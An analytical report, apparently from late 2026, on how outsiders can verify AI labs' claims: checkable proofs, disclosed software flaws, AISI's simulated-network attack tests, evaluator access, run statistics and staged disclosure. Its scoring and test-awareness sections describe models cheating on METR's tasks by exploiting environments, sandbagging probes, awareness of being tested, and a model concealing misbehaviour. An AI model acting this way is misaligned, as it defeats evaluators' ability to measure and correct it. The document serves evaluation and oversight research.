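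Lean's kernel is an example. A flaw in the kernel is serious if it lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and anyone who finds such a flaw can demonstrate it by submitting such a proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published two reports on kernel flaws in August 2026. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's software, including the kernel. He is a useful witness because he had to repair the program regardless of what any lab wanted to say about its model.

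The same reasoning applies to the flaws attributed to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Each flaw that a maintainer reproduced is real, even if the maintainer never used the model. An announced total is weaker evidence when it includes reports that nobody outside the company has examined. Suppose a lab announces 1,000 flaws, and maintainers have examined 100 and confirmed 90. Outsiders can rely on those 90. They can expect about 810 of the other 900 to be real only if the first 100 were a random sample, but a lab has good reason to send its most certain and most serious findings first. Some of the 1,000 may also be duplicates or faults that no attacker could use.

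Publishing a serious software flaw before it is fixed is dangerous, unlike publishing a proof, so finders usually report it under an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy. During that time, the maintainer is often the only outsider who can check the claim. This is still better than a check by someone the lab has picked, because the maintainer has the program, knows it well and loses working hours to every false report. But a maintainer can confirm only the flaws that the lab reports. Measuring how often a model succeeds against a new target requires testing the model itself, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview.

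### How the model got there

Checking that an output is correct doesn't show how it was produced. A proof is equally correct whether a model found it alone in an hour or fifty mathematicians guided the model for a year, but those two histories would imply very different things about what the model can do.

Alpöge has been unusually frank about his part in the Riemann proof. In his announcement, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he said that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude supplied the step he expects to astonish mathematicians. He also admitted that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. This makes it more plausible that Claude did much of the work. But the account comes from an Anthropic employee,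 who published it the day after the company's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. Readers can trust the proof whatever his motives were, because the kernels check it, but the kernels can't check his account of who did what.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every one of its manuscripts came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the computing time for individual problems, although its independent advisory group on mathematics had recommended disclosing prompts and computing costs.

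Failed attempts matter as much as human help. In August 2026 OpenAI presented ten mathematical results and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If nine attempts failed for every success, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, counting the failures.

OpenAI disclosed more about the October manuscripts. It had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If every attempt had used that much, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each of the 372 families. The true figure may be quite different, since failures could have taken more or less time than successes. Readers also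 can't calculate a success rate by dividing 372 by 4,000, because one family may cover several problems, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, and some of the proofs may be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, which would at least let mathematicians see where the model failed.

An earlier exercise avoided part of this difficulty. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians, and shared its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Because OpenAI had not chosen the problems, and there were only ten, readers could see how many the model had tried. Without expert review, it was still hard to tell which answers were correct.

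A valid result may also already be known. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, used "open" to mean that he personally did not know of a solution. The solutions were real, but it took someone who knew the list to see that GPT-5 had not discovered them.

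Originality is harder to judge when the earlier work is unpublished. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Another laboratory could test whether the enzymes work as described, but a successful test would be compatible with both accounts. To apportion the credit, someone would have to use the group's notes and the record of its exchanges with Claude to establish what the group already knew, what it gave Claude and what Claude added. Even if the group's account is right, Claude may have contributed something new, though much less than a reader would assume from the word "discover".

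### Which claims an output can settle

Of the five kinds of claim, a checkable output settles only the claim that something has happened once, and it shows only what the model and the people working with it achieved together. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a major achievement even as joint work. When Mills cites the proof as a public display of the power of unreleased models, readers can be confident that the achievement is real, but they have to rely on Alpöge's account of how much Claude contributed.

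A published output is weak evidence of how often a model produces such results, because the lab chooses which outputs to publish. Dated outputs are also an unreliable measure of how fast a model is improving. In August 2026 Anthropic reported progress on the Riemann hypothesis but did not expect the methods Claude had used to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and by November there was a proof. The model may have improved in those three months, but Alpöge may also have found a better approach, or the effort may have been far greater. Nobody outside the lab can tell these explanations apart without a fixed set of problems and a fixed budget.

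Readers also can't determine from a published transcript what caused a model's behavior, because telling rival explanations apart requires new runs of the model. Showing that the model concealed its reasoning is even harder. Readers would have to trust the lab's word that the transcript was genuine and complete, and they would also need evidence of what the model was computing when it wrote the misleading text.

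A model's outputs cannot show that a danger is absent. OpenAI's model left many of its roughly 4,000 problems unsolved, but it might solve some of them with more time or a better prompt. Likewise, a model that has not yet produced a working attack might still produce one under those conditions.

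## How an outside team re-tests a dangerous capability

Where a model's outputs are not enough, an outside team has to run the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

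A re-test can miss an ability the model has (a false negative) or credit the model with one it lacks (a false positive). Many of these errors come from choices the team makes before the first run.

### Fixing the claim and the version

An outside team has to decide which claim its test should support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) separates three kinds of claim because each needs a different set-up. To claim that a model can take over a network, the team should give it the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To claim that one model is better than another, the team should give both the same tasks, budget and scoring, even if a tailored set-up would get more out of one of them. To claim that a model's safeguards hold, the team should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount. It is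 a mistake to treat a score from a modest shared set-up as the limit of what a model can do.

These recommendations cover a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI left open how outsiders should test a model's inclinations, such as whether it deceives its developers, so the recommendations are least useful for the Axios article's claims about hidden reasoning.

The team also chooses between checking the company's test and designing its own. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls these "confirmation" and "robustness". Confirmation covers re-running a test and reviewing how the company designed it and interpreted the results. The Forum also describes "supplementation", in which outside experts help a company with its own testing. That can improve the test, but it doesn't give the public a separate check.

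Re-running a test is most useful when the result is surprising or close to a threshold. It can expose coding errors, biased scoring, or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. But the team needs a nearly identical model and a full record of the procedure, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that these conditions are often hard to meet. A re-run would also miss a flaw in the test's design, such as a test of weapons-building ability that measures textbook biology instead. Someone reviewing the method could notice that flaw, but would not see errors that appear only when the test runs.

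AISI used its own network, so its result could not confirm any particular figure from Anthropic, but it was not affected by the flaws in Anthropic's tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should generally have this freedom to set their own measures, rather than merely validating the ones a company has picked.

Sometimes outsiders can't realistically run the test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the big labs have the infrastructure and expertise to run such an experiment. Outside assessors therefore spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed its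 training process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. The assessors could judge whether OpenAI had designed the experiment well, but they depended on OpenAI to carry it out.

Finally, the team has to record exactly which checkpoint it tested. After the April test, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Because both checkpoints had the same name, a lab and a verifier could publish different figures for "Mythos Preview" without either making a mistake.

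### What each kind of access adds

Anyone can test a public model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several Chinese models that METR tested with no company involvement. How much an outside team can see of an unreleased model depends on the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options for access, which the table adapts.

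| Access | What the team can do | Errors it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries before release | Set tasks and read the answers | Some false negatives, though the result depends heavily on the prompts |
| A version without refusals, with safety filters off | See what the model can do when it does not decline | False negatives caused by refusals |
| Reasoning text | Tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from inability, and notice when a right answer came from a shortcut | Both |
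| Token probabilities | Read how likely the model was to give an answer, without estimating it from many samples | Both, because chance plays a smaller part |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the team's own data) | Bring out abilities that prompting does not reach | False negatives |
| Weights and activations (the numbers that make up the model, and the values it computes as it works) | Look for concealed abilities inside the model, or change its internal state during a test | False negatives that ordinary queries may never reveal |
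| Training and testing records | See which dangerous subjects the training data covered, whether it contained the test answers, and what the company's own tests found | False positives from memorised answers, and false negatives from gaps in the team's tasks |

The value of access depends heavily on the task, as token probabilities show. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question, a team that can see the probabilities can read off that figure directly. A team relying on ten samples might see one right answer or five. For a 32-step attack, even a team with the probabilities has to run the whole attack repeatedly, because success depends on thousands of words and many actions, and the model could succeed by many routes.

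Charnock and colleagues group these options into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can query the model, including checkpoints and versions without refusals, and see its reasoning text and basic information about it. The middle level adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and detailed accounts of the company's tests. The highest adds full access to the model's internals and much more of the company's records. They think companies could clearly provide the middle level today. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the highest level on a model with private weights.

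Companies have reasons to be careful about giving testers deeper access. A tester can use token probabilities to infer a model's size and parts of its design, and data from a fine-tuning experiment could help an attacker if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by letting testers work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

Deeper access is of limited use to a team that lacks time. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, a team can run the tests it already has, but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. However, the company may change the model considerably over 20 business days, so a team given that long may end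 up describing a version that nobody will use.

In its early work, the AI Security Institute saved time by starting with quick automated tests and running slower ones only if the results were concerning or surprising. But if the quick tests give a false negative, testers don't run the slower tests that might have corrected it.

### Building or borrowing the tasks

A team that borrows public tasks saves months of work, but the model may have seen the answers in training or find them online during the test. OpenAI therefore recommends private or newly written tasks. The team must also keep its tasks private while using the company's servers. OpenAI says it has given testers "zero-data retention" where necessary, meaning it does not store their exchanges with the model.

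A missing file or an unreliable tool can make a new task impossible, and a scoring rule may require a detail that the instructions never mentioned. A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Cooling Tower was meant to test whether a model can attack industrial equipment. The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed it after getting stuck in a part of the simulation made up of ordinary office computers. AISI recognised that this failure was little evidence of whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

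The Last Ones is easier than many real targets because nobody defends the network and the model is not penalized for triggering alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access to them. It could not determine whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. A newspaper that reported this result as "AI can take over corporate networks" would introduce a false positive that was not in AISI's findings.

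Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Besides its simulated networks, AISI has a set of shorter hacking tasks, only six of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI reports that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on computing. That result shows the model's minimum ability, but not how much more it can do. AISI is also unsure how hard some of the tasks are, because it has timed human experts on just over a third of the set and relies on estimates for the rest.

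METR has run into the same problem. In its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Such tasks may leave more room to measure improvement, but a computer can't score them, so readers have to trust the judges' taste as well as their honesty.

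### Getting the most out of the model

A model that attacks a network needs software, called a harness, to run its commands, return the results and keep track of what it has done. A poor harness can hide an ability completely. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed its earlier work as the record grew long while keeping the information it still needed. OpenAI now advises outside testers on getting the most from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool. This should prevent some false negatives, but it makes the verifier depend on the company's knowledge of how to use its model.

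Token budgets matter as much. When AISI raised the limit for each run on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends that testers describe such a score as performance under that budget, not as the most the model can do.

For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens. It knows that this understates what the best models can do, but without the limit they succeed too often for their results to be placed on its scale. The limit makes sense for AISI's purpose of comparing models over several years, but it would be a poor choice for finding out what a determined attacker could achieve.

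A team can also overdo elicitation. If it adjusts its prompts until the model passes a task, then uses the same task for the final score, the result will be too high. The AI Security Institute avoids this by using separate tasks for elicitation and testing. A generous budget can exaggerate a danger if no realistic attacker would pay for it, so OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If each run uses up to 100 million tokens and three of ten runs succeed, each success takes at most about 333 million tokens on average.

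### What ten runs can establish

The same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so a team needs several runs to estimate how often it succeeds. Three successes in ten runs give an estimated rate of 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 65 per cent. Any true rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the result. At a true rate of 7 per cent, three or more successes would occur in only about 2.5 per cent of such tests, and three or fewer would be equally rare at 65 per cent.

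Suppose a lab had said that its model completes the attack 60 per cent of the time, and a verifier then saw 3 successes in 10. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. With n = 10 and p = 0.6, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are about 0.0001, 0.0016, 0.0106 and 0.0425. They add up to 0.055. A lab whose figure was exactly right would therefore see a verifier get three or fewer successes about 5 per cent of the time. That is a reason to doubt the figure and do more runs, but not to accuse the lab of inventing it. If the lab had claimed 90 per cent, three or fewer successes would occur only about once in 100,000 tests, and the verifier could reject the claim.

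The lab's figure probably comes from a small sample too. If the lab had seen 6 successes in 10 runs and the verifier 3 in 10, the two results would barely conflict. With nine successes across the 20 runs and no real difference between the tests, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time.

The same calculation applies to AISI's two checkpoints. On its own, the rise from 3 to 6 completed runs would be weak evidence of improvement, but the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never completed. With so few runs, a tie between two models does not show that they are equally dangerous either. Epoch AI notes that sceptics about Mythos Preview have pointed out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of hacking tests. GPT-5.5 also matched the April checkpoint by completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, but one model could easily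 be twice as reliable as the other.

More runs would make the estimate more precise but use more tokens. Thirty successes in 100 runs would narrow the interval to about 21 to 40 per cent. A team would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 30 and 60 per cent. At up to 100 million tokens a run, that could take 4.2 billion tokens per version.

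One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but a string of failures is less conclusive. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit close to 3/n when n is large. After ten failures the limit is about 26 per cent (3/n gives 30), and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 failures. Even 1 per cent may be too high, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

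These calculations account only for chance. A broken tool may make the model fail all ten runs, and a hundred more runs would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

### Scoring, and what to do about cheating

Scoring is simple when a task has a clear goal, such as obtaining a hidden piece of text that the model can reach only by breaking into a computer. The AI Security Institute has used another AI model to grade written answers against an expert's list of requirements. It adjusts that grader by comparing its scores with those of human experts. Even when a task has a clear goal, the score can be hard to interpret because the model may have reached the goal by cheating.

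METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, a horizon of ten hours does not mean that the model works for ten hours. METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

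METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. In some cases the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
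|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range that METR considers reliable |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It solves four honestly, fails four and cheats on two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if those attempts are excluded, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure therefore puts the horizon below 20 hours, while counting it as success puts it above. The effect was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol because METR has few very long tasks. If the model appears to succeed at most of them, the curve does not fall to 50 per cent within the range tested, and METR has to extend it far beyond the longest task.

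None of the three rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can produce a false negative. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding the fault may take considerable skill, which matters to anyone worried about hacking. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

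METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another team using the same tasks and scoring rule might still get different figures.

The same problem had arisen when METR tested GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. The first calculation, which relied on automatic scoring, gave about 13 hours. People then reviewed the apparent successes and found that some came from exploiting the test. Correcting for those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

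### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research looked for this in GPT-5.5 by leading the model to believe that a high score might cause its developers to remove the ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly. Apollo also read its reasoning and found at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52 per cent of these samples, and in none of the samples without the threat. OpenAI reports both results and advises caution in interpreting the good scores. The scores are good evidence that the model did not sandbag in this test, but weak evidence about how it would behave if it had stronger reasons to sandbag or did not suspect that anyone was checking.

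METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed these incidents, because this suggested that it would notice more serious problems too. That inference holds only if the more serious problems would be as easy to see. METR warns that if a later model misbehaves less, it may have learned to avoid detection. It says that a test shortly before release can't settle this, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

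### What the team has to tell its readers

OpenAI's recommendations end with a list of what a report on such a test should contain. Much of the list overlaps with the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI also asks testers to state the cost, to explain how they looked for cheating, refusals, memorised answers and sandbagging, and to say how any confirmed cases changed the score. It allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, so a report may leave out the information a reader needs.

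METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the last of these items matters. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would have placed the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer observed. If it had published only the highest figure, they would have concluded that the model could do nearly seven weeks of a person's full-time work. Both figures come from the same runs. A lab could announce one and a verifier the other, and readers who did not know the scoring rules would think one of them was lying.

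METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. Since its own measurement had failed, it based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be correct, but it is less independent than a reader would expect from an outside test, and readers can tell only because METR explained what it had relied on.

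The outside team also needs to report when its findings stop applying. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under that rule, AISI's April result would have lapsed within weeks for the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, even though the model's name had not changed.

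## How dangerous details can go to verifiers first

Tests of dangerous abilities produce material that should not be published online, such as questions about weapons and transcripts with working answers. Staged disclosure gives this material to a small vetted group first, and a safer account to the public afterwards. In its full form it has five steps. The lab registers its claim, so that it can't quietly change or drop the claim later. It gives verifiers a sealed package of evidence. The verifiers try to reproduce the result, then publish a graded statement of how well the evidence supports each part of the claim. Finally, the remaining material is released, restricted or destroyed under conditions everyone agreed to at the start. Security researchers and biologists already use most of these steps, though rarely all of them together.

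### A deadline for repairs

Software security has done this the longest. *FLARE-AI* (2026) traces coordinated vulnerability disclosure back three decades. The finder reports a flaw to the maintainer and keeps it secret, often for 90 days, while the maintainer writes a fix. The finder then publishes the details. Without a deadline, a maintainer might keep an embarrassing flaw secret and never fix it. But a strict deadline can expose users. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* recalls that Google and Microsoft fell out in 2015 over Google's rigid 90-day policy.

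Willis (2025) later announced that Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, would keep the 90-day deadline but tell the public about each report within roughly a week of making it. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, without describing the flaw. One entry shows that the team reported a flaw in part of macOS to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027, so everyone can see if Apple misses it.

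Anthropic runs the closest thing to staged disclosure at an AI lab. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview, it withheld details of more than 99 per cent of the software flaws the model had found, because they had not yet been patched. It now keeps a public ledger with 7,349 entries for flaws that it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms, which reproduce the flaws and write reports for the maintainers. According to Anthropic, by 2 November 2026 the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009 of those they reviewed, or 94.2 per cent. That rate may not hold for the rest, since Anthropic gives priority to the most severe findings. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check.

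Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by then, or about 12 per cent. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for others, or after a patch. Many of those dates will probably pass before a fix exists. Anthropic can then publish details that attackers could use, or invoke the policy's exception for compelling security reasons. Soon after the ledger appeared, the security company VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had not revealed ten flaws by what was then a 90-day deadline. Anthropic has since updated the ledger, but nobody outside the company can make it meet its own deadlines.

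### A capability has no patch

A fix can remove a software flaw, but a model's ability to do something dangerous usually comes from the same general skill that makes the model useful, so its developer can't simply remove it. The developer can train the model to refuse, filter its answers, limit who uses it or delay its release. The model still has the ability after these measures, and if someone steals the weights, the developer can't recall them.

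Other models may soon have the same ability, as happened when GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's simulated network. A private report to one company would then reach too few people. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send each report to everyone subscribed to a relevant tag, so that Meta could follow reports about its Llama 3.3 model and government agencies could follow reports about hacking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that infrastructure for telling the many affected parties was "sorely needed". Under an early Anthropic proposal, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, developers would tell one another about significant risks and the remedies they had found.

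Outsiders often find software flaws, and they can publish if the maintainer does nothing. But a lab that discovers a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model is both finder and maintainer, so nobody enforces the deadline. The lab therefore has to register the claim at the start, and the verifiers need the right to publish on a fixed date whether or not the lab is ready.

The waiting period is still useful when there is nothing to patch, because people can strengthen defences elsewhere. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, about an attack on it before publishing, and coordinated with the US standards agency NIST. Changing a few lines of code may not fix a method whose mathematics is weak, but people can avoid adopting it.

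For safety benchmarks, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Someone has to decide who counts as authorised, a question biologists have debated for longer than AI labs have.

### Who may read a dangerous paper

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them. That December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work.

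The board could only advise, and its advice raised a practical problem. Health officials and flu researchers had good reasons to see the missing details, but no organisation was ready to decide who qualified, pass the details on and keep them from spreading further. Flu researchers paused this line of work in January 2012. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board examined revised versions and changed its recommendation. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

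People still disagree about whether the second decision was right, but the first was hard to carry out without a trusted party to hold the details. Some institutions drew lessons from the dispute. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes how the American Society for Microbiology later set up a committee to flag submitted papers whose results could be misused.

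In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere found that AI tools for designing proteins could weaken the screening that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. They worked confidentially with manufacturers and biosecurity groups to improve the screening software. They published their paper in *Science* in October 2025, after the improvements were in wide use, and left the dangerous details with a custodian. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some of the officials and experts they consulted wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint.

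The paper is public, but access to its sensitive data and code is tiered and managed by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material by hazard, from low-risk summaries through technical data to the most sensitive software. Researchers who want access state their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant it. Successful applicants must sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality before they receive anything. IBBIS may declassify material if the risk falls, and may pass it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment, so the arrangement does not depend on yearly payments that a displeased company could stop.

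This comes close to reproducible evidence, because a competent outsider who passes the vetting can repeat the analysis. A critic without an institution behind them may find it harder to get in. IBBIS, the custodian, also has ties to the research. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reported a follow-up test of the improved software, with the data again available only through IBBIS. Its co-authors included people from IBBIS and from companies that make screening software or DNA. Their expertise is hard to find elsewhere, and their involvement doesn't make the result wrong. But if the committee refused an applicant, outsiders would want to know that its reasons had nothing to do with protecting the paper. IBBIS could help by publishing how many people apply, how many it refuses, and its general reasons for refusing them.

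Wittmann and colleagues also hid which company's software produced which results, labeling the four "Provider 1" to "Provider 4". Their performance varied, so knowing which was which would help a DNA manufacturer choose between them, but it would also help someone looking for the weakest.

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues found a way to publish more. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, they studied the same worry in the laboratory with harmless proteins. When a safe substitute resembles the dangerous case closely enough, outsiders can examine the experiment itself and need a custodian only for the remaining details. The main question is then how close the resemblance is, and people can debate that in public.

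Vetting takes work even when everyone agrees on its purpose. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes grading biological AI tools by risk, setting criteria for legitimate users and verifying applicants' identities. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that controlled access also makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool after they get it. A lab could use the same system for its evidence, but the committee would need people who understand AI evaluation as well as biology.

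### Tests that need classified knowledge

Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because most experts outside government aren't allowed to know the right answers. In the United States, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, unless the government has declassified it. Staff at an AI company can ask their model about a weapon, but they usually can't tell whether the reply is accurate and dangerous or merely plausible.

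In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists questioned Claude models to see whether their answers could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two organisations had developed a classifier, a program that tries to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It said the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests and was already running on Claude's traffic.

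The public could check that the partnership existed, since both sides acknowledged it. Anyone could also ask Claude ordinary questions about reactors or nuclear medicine and see whether it refused without good reason. But outsiders could not find out the more important results, including which of Claude's answers had worried the specialists and how close the model had come to giving useful help. Releasing the transcripts would have been dangerous, and even saying that one answer was wrong might reveal something about the right one. Readers without a security clearance could not have judged the transcripts anyway.

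So the public had to rely on NNSA's judgement, on Anthropic's account of it, and on both organisations having asked the right questions. There is fairly good reason to trust NNSA's judgement, because few people know more about nuclear weapons than its specialists, but they may not know how to get the most out of a language model. NNSA could reduce this doubt without revealing secrets by saying which model versions it tested, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and whether Anthropic changed anything as a result. A second team with clearance could also repeat the work. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two main American laboratories for designing nuclear weapons, already review each other's weapons work.

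### Fingerprints for documents

Some parts of staged disclosure depend less on trusting people. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to recover the file from the string or to create a second file with the same string. A lab can therefore publish the hash of a secret document and reveal the document months later. Anyone can then hash the document the same way and check whether the strings match.

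Anthropic does this for each flaw in its ledger. Its *About this dashboard* explains that the hashed file contains the affected project's name, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the hash of a second file that demonstrates it. When the period of secrecy ends, Anthropic publishes the first file, and readers can check that nobody rewrote it after the maintainer replied.

A hash proves that a document existed but not that it is true, since a false report would also match its own hash. The hash doesn't contain a date either. Anthropic says that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than when it calculated or listed the hash. To prove a date, the lab needs an outsider, such as a public archive, to have saved a copy of the hash at the time. Anthropic also leaves a field empty if it did not know the answer when it computed the hash, so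 an early hash may cover a title and a description but little evidence.

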